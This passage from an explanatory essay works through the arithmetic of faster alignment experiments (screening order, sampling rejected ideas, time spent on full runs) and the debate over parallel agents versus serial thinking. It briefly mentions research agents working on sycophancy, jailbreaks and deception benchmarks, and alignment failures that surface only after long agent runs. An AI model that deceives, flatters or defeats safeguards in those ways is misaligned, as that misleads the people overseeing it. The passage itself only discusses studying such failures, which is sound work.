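The total is 218 hours, or about nine days. Successive halving, described earlier, could reduce the compute for the screen, but the screen takes less than a tenth of the total time.

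The second model comes before the later training because it is a quicker test. Suppose test A takes t_A hours and rejects a share p_A of ideas, and test B takes t_B hours and rejects p_B. If the two tests reject ideas independently, running A before B takes

t_A + (1 − p_A) × t_B

hours per idea on average. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that the test with the smaller t / p should come first. For example, suppose the second model takes 4 hours and rejects 40% of ideas, while the later training takes 24 hours and rejects two-thirds. The ratios are 10 and 36 hours. Starting with the second model takes 18.4 hours per idea on average, compared with 25.3 the other way round.

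Every cut can also lose good ideas. The screen should be especially lenient, because the later stages can still remove its false positives.

A team can estimate how many good ideas it wrongly rejected by giving a random sample of the rejects a full run. If it rejects 39 ideas, tests m of them and finds that k work, it missed about 39 × k / m good ideas. The sample has to be random because near misses are more likely to work than typical rejects, so choosing them would inflate the estimate. If the team has enough GPUs to do these runs in parallel with its others, they add no calendar time.

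Testing two rejects provides little evidence on its own. Even if neither works, the share of good ideas among the rejects could be as high as 78% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). After ten similar projects with the same procedure, the team would have tested 20 rejects, and if none worked, that upper limit would fall to 14%. The team should also record which stage dropped each idea, so that if a reject works, they can tell which cut was too strict.

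### The time that full runs still take

Suppose a team goes through ten successive two-hour rounds, followed by two full runs that each take a week. The second full run has to wait because it depends on the result of the first. The total is

10 × 2 + 2 × 168 = 356 hours

and the full runs account for 94% of it. If all twelve experiments were full runs, they would take 12 weeks, so the shortcuts make the project 5.7 times as fast. Making the quick rounds instantaneous would raise that only to 6 times. For a model like the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, which took 56 days to train and evaluate, two successive runs from scratch would take 16 weeks, and the ten quick rounds would be less than 1% of the total.

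At this point, a more faithful screen can save more time than a faster one. If each full run has a 50% chance of success and the team continues until one succeeds, it needs two runs on average. A screen that raises the chance to 70% reduces the average to 1.43 runs, which saves 96 hours. The team could spend up to four more days on screening without finishing later on average.

Doing full runs in parallel also saves time. If the team tries two ideas a week and each has an independent 50% chance of success, it has a 75% chance of at least one success each week. The average wait for a success falls from two weeks to 1.33, but the team uses a third more compute on average. This works only if the team has two promising ideas ready at the same time.

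Some alignment problems may be impossible to study with short experiments. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. In that case, alignment research might progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to forecast whether an intervention will work, and looking for short measurements that reliably predict the results of long ones.

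### Parallel experiments and serial thinking

Researchers disagree about how much alignment research as a whole would speed up if experiments ran faster. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of parallel agents could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. Agents are also relatively inexpensive. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model use at about $4 an hour, not counting GPUs, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

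Others argue that the scarce resource is serial time, the years in which each piece of thinking builds on the last. Suppose a theory of safe AI needs four insights, each of which takes five years and depends on the previous one. A hundred people would still need at least 20 years to finish it. On this view, running many quick experiments on existing models produces knowledge that a large group could gather at any time, and does little to advance the slow conceptual work.

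The argument is strongest against adding more workers. In a 48-hour search with 1.6-hour cycles, five agents can test 150 methods, but a sequence of methods that build on each other can be at most 30 long. Doubling the number of agents would allow 300 tests without lengthening that sequence. Shortening the cycle does allow more successive steps. Thirty week-long experiments in a row would take 30 weeks instead of 48 hours, so for questions that experiments can answer, the shortcuts save serial time too.

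Parallel workers may also explore less than you would expect from their number. In the sycophancy search by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. When they gave each of the five agents on a jailbreak team a different idea from a human, the variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the results didn't improve. Wen and colleagues, however, found that nine agents progressed faster and reached a higher final score when given different directions. The jailbreak result is stronger evidence because it comes from seven teams, while Wen and colleagues compared one team of each kind, but it concerns a different problem.

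Defenders of parallel work reply that nobody knows in advance which direction will succeed. If each direction has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average, ten independent directions would produce a first success after an average of three years, just as if everyone had worked together perfectly. But if each direction also needs at least ten years of groundwork, followed by an average of 20 more, the first success takes 12 years on average, and adding more directions can't bring it below ten.

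Shorter experiments help directly if the main remaining task in alignment research is to reduce problems that researchers can already measure, but they help much less if nobody yet knows what to measure. The agents made fast progress because someone had already built benchmarks for deception, sycophancy and the other failures.

AI systems might eventually speed up the conceptual work too, but the wait for full runs would then matter more. For example, a project with 100 days of thinking and two successive week-long runs takes 114 days. If the thinking became 100 times faster, the project would take 15 days, and the full runs would take up 14 of those days.
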